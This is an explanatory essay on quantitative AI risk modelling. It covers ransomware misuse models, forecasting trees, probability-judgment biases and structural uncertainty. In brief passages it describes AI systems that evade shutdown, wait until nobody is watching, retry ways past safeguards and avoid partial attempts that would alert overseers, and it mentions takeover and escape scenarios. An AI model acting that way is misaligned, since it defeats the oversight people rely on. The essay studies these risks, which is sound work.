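The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act now calls for this kind of analysis. Developers of the most advanced models are expected to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but the code doesn't define that standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

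In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a version of probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for the methods of the Reactor Safety Study and its successors. Assessors start from features of an AI system, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then work backward from types of harm to the features that could produce them. Rasmussen's team also searched for accidents in both directions.

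Wisakanto and colleagues replace exact probabilities with wide bands, which may span a factor of ten, because there is little data on new or rare events. Multiplying these bands widens them quickly. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

Another option is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that influence it. The network can show one cause affecting many later events, and such common causes are easy to miss in an ordinary chain. But the number of probabilities to estimate for an event doubles with each added yes-or-no influence, so an event with three influences needs eight and one with ten needs 1,024.

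### A ransomware attack from start to finish

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built nine such models of cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them in full, in which a gang of about ten criminals attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees, steals their data, encrypts their files and demands a ransom.

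The model starts with the losses such gangs would cause without useful AI. It assumes that they always manage to find a vulnerable company and obtain their tools. Nine more steps then have to succeed:

| Step | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025 | Benchmark for AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through a software flaw | 60% | 66% | BountyBench |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% | BountyBench |
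| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% | BountyBench |
| Map the network | 85% | not re-estimated | none |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% | Cybench |
| Collect data | 90% | not re-estimated | none |
| Control the attack from outside | 90% | not re-estimated | none |
| Send the data out | 85% | not re-estimated | none |
| Encrypt files and defeat backups | 80% | 82% | Cybench |

Without AI, the probabilities multiply to a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Murray and colleagues assume that 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year, which gives 128 successful attacks. At about $0.8 million each in ransom and recovery costs, the yearly loss is about $102 million.

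Some of these inputs come from records. Two firms that track ransomware report that about 30% of victims pay, and an industry survey gives the cost of recovery. But most of the step probabilities are judgments informed by scattered statistics. For example, the 50% estimate for running malicious code has a plausible range of 20% to 90%.

The number of gangs is the product of another chain of estimates. Murray and colleagues assume 700 criminal groups of all sizes, of which about 200 are gangs of the right kind. They suppose that 40% of these attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws, which leaves about ten gangs. The second 40% comes from ransomware attacks in general, so it would be wrong here if gangs that choose smaller companies prefer different methods. The range for the number of gangs is 1 to 40,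 which by itself would put the yearly loss anywhere from $10 million to $410 million.

The model uses benchmarks only when it includes AI, and they don't supply any of its probabilities. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. A score on either shows how hard a task an AI can complete. Experts then estimate how often a gang would succeed at each step with the help of an AI that good. Some steps are only loosely related to the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues admit that neither is ideal for predicting whether AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom, and they use Cybench mainly because it includes cryptography.

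Nine cybersecurity experts made these judgments for the ransomware model, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, so for the other eight models Murray and colleagues had a language model play five invented specialists. The simulated specialists also made estimates for the ransomware model, and the third column of the table shows the values they gave as most likely.

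With those values, the chance of a successful attack rises from 6.4% to about 10%, and the yearly loss to about $160 million if nothing else changes. This calculation is rough because multiplying the most likely values doesn't give the most likely product. Murray and colleagues instead draw thousands of values from each expert's range. They take all the values in a draw from the same expert, which avoids the mixing of different people's views that distorted *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

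The human experts expected AI to increase the total loss far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. Yet the two groups' step probabilities differed by only 6% on average. They disagreed mainly about quantities such as the number of attackers, which have no upper limit, whereas a 6.4% chance of success can rise at most sixteenfold before reaching 100%. More accurate step probabilities would therefore resolve only a small part of the disagreement about the total loss.

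Current AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine models and reduced it in two. The reductions may be partly an artefact, since the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the ones they started from, which removed some of the worst cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Despite its detail, the model is closer to a chain than a tree. Its designers considered drawing every route through a company's network but decided against it, because no one network is typical and the number of estimates needed might have been impossible to collect. They kept a few gates for steps that an attacker can complete in several ways. If two independent methods of gaining administrator rights each work 45% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 45% for one who has to choose.

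### Choosing events for what they would teach

Each event in a fault tree helps to cause the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees instead include an event if learning whether it happened would change a forecast of the outcome, even if the event causes nothing. For example, a public test in which an AI evades shutdown might harm nobody but still change the forecast a lot.

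Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 2%. Event A has a 30% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 5%. If it doesn't happen, the forecast has to fall to 0.7%, so that the two possibilities still average 2%. The forecast would move by 1.8 percentage points on average. Event B would raise the forecast to 50% but has only a 1% chance of happening, so the forecast would move by only about 1 point on average. Event A is therefore the better one to ask about, although event B would be more alarming.

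For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed AI experts and skilled general forecasters to find such events. To measure how informative the resulting questions were, they asked eight superforecasters how each answer would change their forecasts. The average question about events up to 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites, but eight people are a small sample, and they were predicting how they would change their minds. Metaculus put the best questions to the public in its own *Conditional Trees* (2024), which defines the final outcome as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

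The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration used the same idea to study disagreement. The median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among eleven people worried about AI and 0.12% among eleven sceptics. Both groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most. The institute reported that neither group moved much toward the other during the project. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the gap between their forecasts by only about one percentage point, or 5% of the gap.

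The answer to a question can change both sides' estimates without bringing them closer together. Suppose the worried group would raise its estimate from 20% to 26% if evaluators found a dangerous ability and lower it to 14% if they didn't, while the sceptics would move to 1% or to almost zero. Finding the ability would widen the gap from about 20 points to 25, because the worried group's estimate would rise by more points than the sceptics'. Not finding it would narrow the gap to about 14 points.

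The small share explained may also mean that the underlying disagreement is about events after 2030, or about general expectations of how the world works that no single event can test. Either would limit how far a more detailed tree could settle the argument.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

For a few of the steps in the ransomware model, forecasters have data comparable to the nuclear engineers' failure rates for valves and pumps. They can count how often an AI solves a benchmark task or how often a victim pays the ransom. They know much less about how often each stage of a real attack succeeds, since criminals seldom publicise their failures and companies can report only the attacks they detect.

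Murray and colleagues could compare their result with an outside estimate. Extended to all ransomware criminals, their figures imply about $600 million a year in ransoms, and the outside estimate for 2024 was $813 million. Nobody can make such a comparison for Barrett and Baum's top event, and there is no measured frequency for a superintelligence escaping containment or for deployed AI systems permanently disempowering humanity. A laboratory can count how often a present-day system misbehaves in a test, but using that count to estimate the probability of escape or disempowerment requires a judgment about more capable systems in different circumstances.

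Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI system, unlike a power plant, doesn't divide neatly into parts with their own failure rates, and that it may fail in ways nobody has included in a tree. They compare modelling it to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Unlike a valve, an AI system could wait to act until nobody is watching. If a safeguard stops 99% of dangerous actions, a random fault gets past it one time in 100. But a system that can try 200 different actions, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then repeat whatever worked. Human attackers adapt as well. Murray and colleagues mention a ransomware group known for stealing and encrypting data that now increasingly just steals it, which makes older figures on its methods less useful.

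Adaptation also weakens the evidence from near misses, which nuclear engineers could use to check their estimates. An AI system that understood its situation might avoid partial attempts that would alert people. A long record without incidents would then be much less reassuring than the same record for a pump.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses a different method instead of fault trees and event trees. The method maps who or what controls each part of a system and identifies how a control action could become unsafe. This method can find weaknesses in supervision that don't begin with a broken part, but it doesn't produce a probability.

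Barrett and Baum accept that losing control to a machine would be new, but reply that the analysis still concerns people, technologies and sequences of events, as with other technological disasters. They add that all models are wrong, but that theirs can still show where the main uncertainties are. Murray and colleagues say that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods, and that published numbers let critics identify exactly which estimate they reject. They leave new defences out of their models and assume that criminals can get around an AI's safeguards, but propose adding a factor for the chance that criminals get unrestricted access.

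That factor would help only if somebody kept updating it, because both the safeguards and the ways around them change. Setting the factor at 50% would halve the model's estimate of the harm from AI, but a newly discovered way around the safeguards could raise the factor to nearly 100% overnight.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) answers the complaint that the numbers are mostly opinion by pointing out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on expert judgment. This is a fair defence of the ransomware model, because specialists have seen its steps many times and can compare the total with real losses. The defence is much weaker for an AI takeover tree such as Barrett and Baum's, where most of the important branches require judging events that no one has experienced. The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study were wary of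 such judgments even for reactors.

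## Experiments on whether splitting a question changes the answer

Psychologists have found that people often answer a question differently when they judge it in parts rather than as a whole. Most of the experiments concern ordinary matters such as illness, sport and cars that won't start. Multiplying the probabilities of several things that must all happen tends to give a lower answer than judging them together. Listing the ways something could happen tends to raise the answer. Both effects can occur when people estimate the probability of AI catastrophe step by step.

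### Events that must all happen

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. People judged the series too much by the probability of each event, so they overestimated the chance that all the events would happen.

A single draw from a bag in which half the marbles are red has a 50% chance of being red. Seven draws from a bag that is 90% red, with the marble replaced each time, have only a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of all being red. The seven draws are the worse bet, but they look better to someone who is thinking mainly of the 90%. Multiplying out the seven probabilities corrects the mistake.

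Bar-Hillel also found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. If 10% of the marbles are red, the chance of getting at least one red marble in seven draws is 52%, but this sounds unlikely because each draw has only a 10% chance.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied a more basic error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They described Linda to 142 undergraduates as a bright, outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

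Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to see the point:

| Version of the question | Participants | Made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Change the first to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
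| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

The students were apparently judging how well each statement fitted Linda. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

People who knew the subject also made this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians problems such as ranking the symptoms of a woman with a blood clot in her lung by how likely they were. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition, and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of a common and an unusual symptom as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

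The experiment closest to forecasting AI risk involved 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together.

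This result has a more charitable explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have realised that an invasion was a plausible cause of a suspension, which the others had overlooked. If so, their higher estimate may have been nearer the truth. This explanation doesn't work for Linda or the physicians, because in those experiments the same people compared both possibilities.

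Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a scenario contains a cause and an effect, people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect would be given the cause. This conditional probability is higher than the probability that both happen, so it pulls their answer up. Multiplying explicit steps corrects the error because the forecaster estimates the conditional probability separately. If a forecaster puts the invasion at 1% and the suspension at 30% if it happens, the chance of both is 0.3%. The total probability of a suspension must then be at least 0.3%, since relations might also break down for some other reason.

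A forecaster who estimates the probability of AI catastrophe directly can make the same error after reading a detailed story. Explaining how a dangerous system took over the power grid makes the story more convincing but less likely to be true.

### Ways in which something could happen

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing. Listing an event's possible forms like this, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. When people judge each of several possibilities separately, their probabilities usually add up to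 more than 100%.

People might take the longer description as a hint that the experimenter thinks the event is likely. To rule this out, the researchers asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. An arbitrary digit couldn't be a hint, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Physicians at Stanford University showed a similar bias when judging the case of a woman in an emergency room.

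The effect also appeared among 32 men with experience planning searches for missing persons, who gave probabilities for a fictional case. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. This effect could lead a search team to waste time looking in the wrong place, though the list might also have reminded the planners of something they should have considered.

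Listing possibilities doesn't always raise the answer. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of them alone. The pattern of answers suggested that people were averaging the likelihoods of A and B. This doesn't contradict Tversky and Koehler, who compared a list with a general description of the same event, whereas Carlson and Yates compared a list with one of its members. Someone who reads five routes to AI catastrophe may therefore give a higher total probability than someone asked only about "AI catastrophe", but one still too low to be consistent with the probabilities they would give the separate routes.

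The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the effect on political experts. Consultants had promoted scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, reasoning that people who imagine a wider range of futures will be less sure of the one they expect. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about his book on expert political judgment, Tetlock had experts imagine ways Canada might break up and gave them a similar exercise about the Japanese economy.

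Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for all the possibilities in the Canadian problem added up to 158%. The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised the probabilities of events that didn't happen. Specialists in the topic who were open to many ideas made the worst mistakes, while experts committed to one big theory were more likely to dismiss the odd scenarios.

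An expert could divide every figure by 1.58, a cut of 37%, to bring the total back to 100%. But the forecasts would still be distorted if imagining the scenarios had inflated the strangest outcomes the most. People who list routes to AI catastrophe have even less protection against inflated estimates, because the probabilities of those routes need not add up to any particular total. They may never notice that they have inflated every route unless they also list the routes to safety and check that all the probabilities add up to 100%.

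### Branches missing from a tree

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examines how the layout of a tree affects judgments about why a car won't start. One group of experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. A second group saw a tree with three of the branches missing.

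The second group should have added all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they added only about half. Suppose the missing branches account for 40 cars and the original "other" category for 10. The new "other" category should contain 50 cars, but the mechanics would put about 30 there and divide the remaining 20 among the branches they could see. People who weren't mechanics did considerably worse.

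Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree split it into two branches. An analyst can therefore influence readers by leaving out some branches and showing others in more detail, without stating anything false.

People put too little in the "other" category, possibly because they don't think of the missing causes, are unsure which causes belong under the remaining headings, or trust the person who drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. The right remedy depends on the reason. A warning that the tree is incomplete might help people who trust it too much, but if people can't think of what is missing, it would be better to have them search for more causes before they give any numbers.

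The mechanics at least knew that all 100 cars had failed, so any cases they took from one branch had to go to another. Someone estimating the risk from AI has no fixed total, so if they forget a route to catastrophe, its probability may disappear from the estimate. This experiment gives reason to distrust figures like Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his chain, because he made it after spending a long time thinking about his six premises.

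### Whether splitting makes answers more accurate

These experiments show that people give inconsistent answers when asked the same question in two ways, but either answer could be nearer the truth. To measure accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers they can look up.

In 1975 Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon divided 151 people at random into two groups. One group estimated quantities directly, and the other estimated the parts of each quantity, which the researchers then combined. Splitting made the answers more accurate, especially when people knew little about the quantity. To see why this might work, suppose someone guesses directly how many toothbrushes people buy each year in a country of 70 million. They could easily be wrong by a factor of 20. But most people have some idea of how often they replace a toothbrush, and two or three a year gives 140 to 210 million.

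Donald MacGregor reached a similar conclusion when he reviewed this research in 2001. He recommended splitting questions about highly uncertain quantities, such as very large numbers, and advised against it when people already have a good idea of the answer. He also warned that estimates made by multiplying parts are especially sensitive to errors in the parts that go in the same direction.

The results for probabilities are less encouraging. Henrion and colleagues found little benefit from splitting when they asked people for probability distributions, which show how likely different values of a quantity are, instead of single best guesses. Giving a distribution is closer to what forecasters of AI risk do, although a distribution for a quantity isn't the same as the probability of a single event.

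Splitting a question helps most when people know the parts better than the whole. The nuclear engineers had failure rates for pumps but none for meltdowns. Carlsmith's chain includes the chance that AI disempowers humanity after causing a trillion dollars of damage, and it is much less clear that anyone knows this better than the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. Feasibility may be the best-known part of the chain, because researchers can follow AI progress from year to year.

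Splitting a question also improves the estimate only if the combined error from the parts is usually smaller than the error in a direct answer. Suppose each of six probabilities is wrong by a factor of 1.3. If all six are too low, their product is too low by a factor of 4.8. If each is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9. For AI risk the errors probably won't cancel so well, since someone who underestimates how hard alignment is will tend to set several of the probabilities too low.

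A chain also requires people to judge conditional probabilities, and some evidence suggests they can do this reasonably well. In one experiment, people looked briefly at pictures of shapes and estimated the probability that a shape had one feature given that it had another. These estimates were closer to the truth than those obtained by dividing people's estimates for both features together by their estimates for the second. This supports asking for each conditional probability directly, as Carlsmith does. But the participants had just seen the shapes, whereas a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI has already done enormous harm. Other experiments have found that the probabilities people give for two events, for both together, and for one given the other are often mathematically inconsistent.

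### Forecasts of AI risk

A direct test of whether splitting the question changes estimates of AI risk would randomly assign some people to estimate the chance of catastrophe as a whole and others to estimate the probability of each of six steps, with neither group seeing the other's version. None of the forecasts described so far comes from such a test. Carlsmith wrote all his reformulations himself, and the superforecasters who produced three different totals had all read his report.

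The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to such an experiment in one respect. One participant thought that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's steps and put in their own numbers, while others presumably worked differently. But the forecasters chose their own methods, so any difference in their totals might reflect who chose to split the question rather than the effect of splitting it. The organisers also gave everyone a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and this could have influenced forecasters whichever method they used.

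The tournament asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of people died within five years. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the superforecasters' median answers:

| Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.38% |

Extinction would almost certainly count as a catastrophe, so dividing the second row by the first gives a 1% chance of extinction if there is a catastrophe by 2030, and 18% if there is one by 2100. These figures are rough, because the medians may come from different people. The 2100 figure may be higher because the superforecasters thought that later AI would be more capable of killing everyone. But it is also hard to give sensible answers as small as one in a million, and someone asked directly for the chance of extinction after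 an AI catastrophe by 2030 might not have said 1%.

Some participants had trouble with the basic rules of probability. One forecaster in the tournament reported seeing people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, although anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. This is the same kind of error as the one about Linda. The forecaster hoped the organisers had filtered out such answers.

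The tournament also compared a direct estimate with one built from parts, but for the arrival of transformative AI rather than for catastrophe. In a survey at the end, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined by a jump of more than 15% in world economic output. The organisers then put the superforecasters' forecasts of computing costs, spending and progress in algorithms into Cotra's model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power needed to train transformative AI. The result was about 35%, more than nine times the direct estimate.

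Splitting the question may have raised the superforecasters' answer, but the model also relied on Cotra's figures for how much computing power transformative AI needs. If the superforecasters thought it needed much more, or that computing power alone wouldn't be enough, their two sets of answers could be consistent. They might also have expected AI to have a smaller effect on the economy. The gap shows how much the choice of parts can matter, but not that splitting a question leads people to give higher probabilities.

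The format of a question can have a much larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the general public about the risk of human extinction, and changing the format lowered the median estimate from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The two formats differed in the example probabilities people saw and in whether they answered with percentages or odds, so either change could be responsible.

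This is only indirect evidence about chains, because nobody had split the question into steps. But it shows that many people don't have a stable belief about extinction risk for a survey to measure. Someone who writes 5% may only mean "unlikely", and someone who sees examples of one-in-a-million events may realise that they can give a much smaller number. A direct estimate from the public is therefore a poor standard for judging whether a chain's answer is too low.

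Splitting might help such people because it avoids very small numbers. Six equally probable steps multiply to 1 in 15 million if each has a probability of about 6%, and to 5% if each has a probability of about 61%. Many people who can't choose between 5% and 1 in 15 million could probably say whether 6% or 61% was nearer to their own estimate for a particular step, given the earlier ones.

### Opposite effects in a six-step chain

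If a forecaster's direct estimate of AI catastrophe is 15% but the probabilities they give for six steps multiply to 4%, the experiments suggest at least two explanations. The forecaster may have based the 15% on a vivid story and forgotten how many things had to happen for it to come true, in which case multiplying the steps corrects a conjunction error. Or they may have given several steps too low a probability because they failed to imagine that the earlier steps had already happened, a mistake Yudkowsky claims people usually make. Both could be true, in which case the figure that best fits their beliefs lies between 4% and 15%.

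Tversky and Kahneman's conjunction experiments don't settle Yudkowsky's claim. Participants didn't estimate a long series of conditional probabilities, so the results can't show whether the product of such a series would be too low.

The way each step is described can raise or lower the product. Support theory predicts that people would give Carlsmith's disempowerment step a higher probability if its description listed ways AI systems might keep gaining power, such as copying themselves, hiring people and breaking into other computers. They would probably give it a lower probability if the description instead listed ways of stopping the systems, such as cutting off their electricity or using other AI to find them.

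Small changes of this kind compound over six steps. Suppose forecasters would give each step 60% after reading a neutral description, which makes the product 4.7%. If descriptions of how the steps could happen raise each figure to 66%, the product rises to 8.3%. If descriptions of how they could fail lower each figure to 54%, the product falls to 2.5%. Forecasters who read the two kinds of description would then differ by more than a factor of three, even though they judged the same six steps and multiplied correctly.

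The chain may also lead people to overlook catastrophes that don't follow it, as the incomplete tree did with the mechanics. Listing other routes separately could correct this, but imagining many scenarios can make unlikely ones seem too probable, as it did for Tetlock's experts.

These effects depend on who is answering and how the writer describes the steps, so there is no standard correction for a six-step estimate. Researchers could measure some of them by giving different groups the same chain with different descriptions. A forecaster working alone can at least write down how each step could happen and how it could fail, in similar detail, before estimating its probability. Support theory also predicts a smaller bias when people judge frequencies, so it may help to ask in how many of 100 imagined futures the step would happen.

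## Allowing for a wrong structure

A chain can give the wrong total even if every figure in it is right. For example, if a catastrophe can happen without one of the steps, better figures for the same steps won't fix the total. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether a chain has the right steps, in the right order and with the right links between them.

### Ways a structure can be wrong

A chain may leave out a route to the outcome. Nuclear engineers call this completeness uncertainty. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a workshop on a model built from Carlsmith's six premises. Participants pointed out that rapid technological or social change might spiral into catastrophe without any AI system seeking power, and none of the premises covers that.

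Participants also doubted the step in Carlsmith's chain that requires a trillion dollars of damage before humanity loses power. They thought it was a poor fit for a silent coup that relies on manipulation and economic pressure, or for a trusted system that gains its resources legally. If a fifth of AI takeovers would happen without that damage, the chain's estimate of 5.1% covers only four fifths of the risk, and the full figure is 6.4%.

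Steps can overlap. Carlsmith's alignment premise requires misaligned systems to look attractive to deploy, so his 40% estimate already allows for tests that expose dangerous systems before deployment. A forecaster who then lowers the power-seeking estimate because of the same tests counts them twice.

The steps can be multiplied in any order, but the estimate can still be wrong if it assumes the wrong order of events. For example, researchers might solve alignment after dangerous systems exist but before those systems do permanent harm. The modeller who surveyed 42 forum readers about Carlsmith's premises later rebuilt the chain as a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, and unrelated disasters such as nuclear war. About a fifth of the answers put alignment before catastrophe, but a model that used only the median dates, 2054–2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment,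 would always have the solution arrive too late. Drawing dates from the full range of answers cut the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of that fall isn't reassuring, because it comes from runs in which another disaster happened before the AI one.

A step treated as yes-or-no may be a matter of degree. Suppose alignment has a 40% chance of being easy, a 40% chance of being fairly hard and a 20% chance of being very hard, and that the chance of catastrophe in those cases is 1%, 10% and 60%. The total chance of catastrophe is 16.4%. A chain whose first step is "alignment is very hard" counts only the last case and gives 12%. The workshop's organisers suggest replacing this kind of step with a range of difficulties, each with its own chance of success.

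Finally, a deadline can make a delayed catastrophe look like an avoided one. If the chain ends in 2070, a takeover in 2071 counts as no catastrophe, and a war that held AI back for five years would appear to reduce the risk even if it only postponed the takeover. Carlsmith says later dates would raise his figures. The deadline is a fault only if people read the result as the long-run risk.

### The chance that the argument is unsound

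A forecaster who finds one of these faults can correct it. The harder problem is a fault nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for it. If a safety report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, they argue, that is only the probability given that the report's own argument is sound. The full probability, with X standing for the disaster, is:

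P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. Some risk remains even if the report's estimate is zero, because the report could be flawed and the disaster possible after all.

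Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, draws the same distinction. An argument may support near-certainty if it is correct, but a person should be less sure than that because the argument could be wrong.

Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite a study by Cokol and colleagues, who found that journals retract about six biomedical papers in 100,000 and estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That range is a lower limit on the rate of serious error, because many flawed papers never get retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Even with lives at stake, hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time.

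Ord and colleagues split an argument into theory, model and calculation to estimate the chance that it is sound. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory but a bad model, which left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

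The calculation in an AI chain is a few multiplications, so almost all the doubt concerns theory and model. Instrumental convergence belongs to the theory, and the choice of steps to the model. Someone who gives the theory a 90% chance of being good enough, the model 90% if the theory is, and the arithmetic 99% arrives at about 80% for the whole argument. (This is itself a three-step chain, and somebody could raise all the usual objections to it.)

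### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested the idea on particle colliders, which smash particles together. Some people feared that one at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions all the time, and the Moon and stars have survived them. An analysis that formed a key part of the safety report put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

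That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3%. Most mistakes would be harmless, but if disaster followed in even one in 1,000 cases where the analysis was flawed, the added risk would be three in a million, which is 1,500 times the published limit.

The argument from cosmic rays had a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because every observer would live on a surviving planet even if such collisions usually destroyed planets. After correcting for this, they still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, 2,000 times lower than the earlier limit.

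The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a different fear, that it might create black holes. Giddings and Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which still works if the earlier ones fail. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, they either would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

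Ord and colleagues thought this approach was much stronger than a single argument, but still not enough. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. The second term of the formula then has to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. They stressed that the numbers were only illustrative.

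### The formula applied to a chain

A chain about AI can be called "sound" if its steps and links are good enough that roughly right figures for the individual steps give a roughly right product. Some steps in a sound chain may still fail to happen. A chain is unsound if it gets the relation between the steps and the outcome wrong.

Take the 0.4% estimate for transformative AI by 2043. Suppose the chain is 80% likely to be sound, and that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in time if it isn't. The total is:

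0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 10% = 0.32% + 2% = 2.3%

Nearly all of this comes from the second term. Kokotajlo's figures for Carlsmith's premises multiply to 44%, and with the same two assumptions his total falls to 37%. The table applies them to several products:

| Product of the chain | First term | Second term | Total | Share from the second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002% (Thorstad's review) | 0.000016% | 2% | 2.0% | over 99.9% |
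| 0.4% (transformative AI by 2043) | 0.32% | 2% | 2.3% | 86% |
| 5.1% (Carlsmith) | 4.1% | 2% | 6.1% | 33% |
| 44% (Kokotajlo) | 35% | 2% | 37% | 5% |
| 95% (an invented pessimist) | 76% | 2% | 78% | 3% |

The very small products are the least robust. On these assumptions the total can't go below 2%, so it is nearly the same whether the chain gives one in a thousand or one in five million. It depends much more on the assumptions themselves. If the chance of the outcome in the unsound case is 1% instead of 10%, the second row's total is 0.5%, and if it is 30%, the total is 6.3%. Going from 1% to 30% moves Kokotajlo's total only from 35% to 41%.

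Each extra step in a chain tends to lower the product of the probabilities, and it is also another step that could be badly chosen. If each of ten steps has an independent 2% chance of being badly chosen, there is an 18% chance that at least one is.

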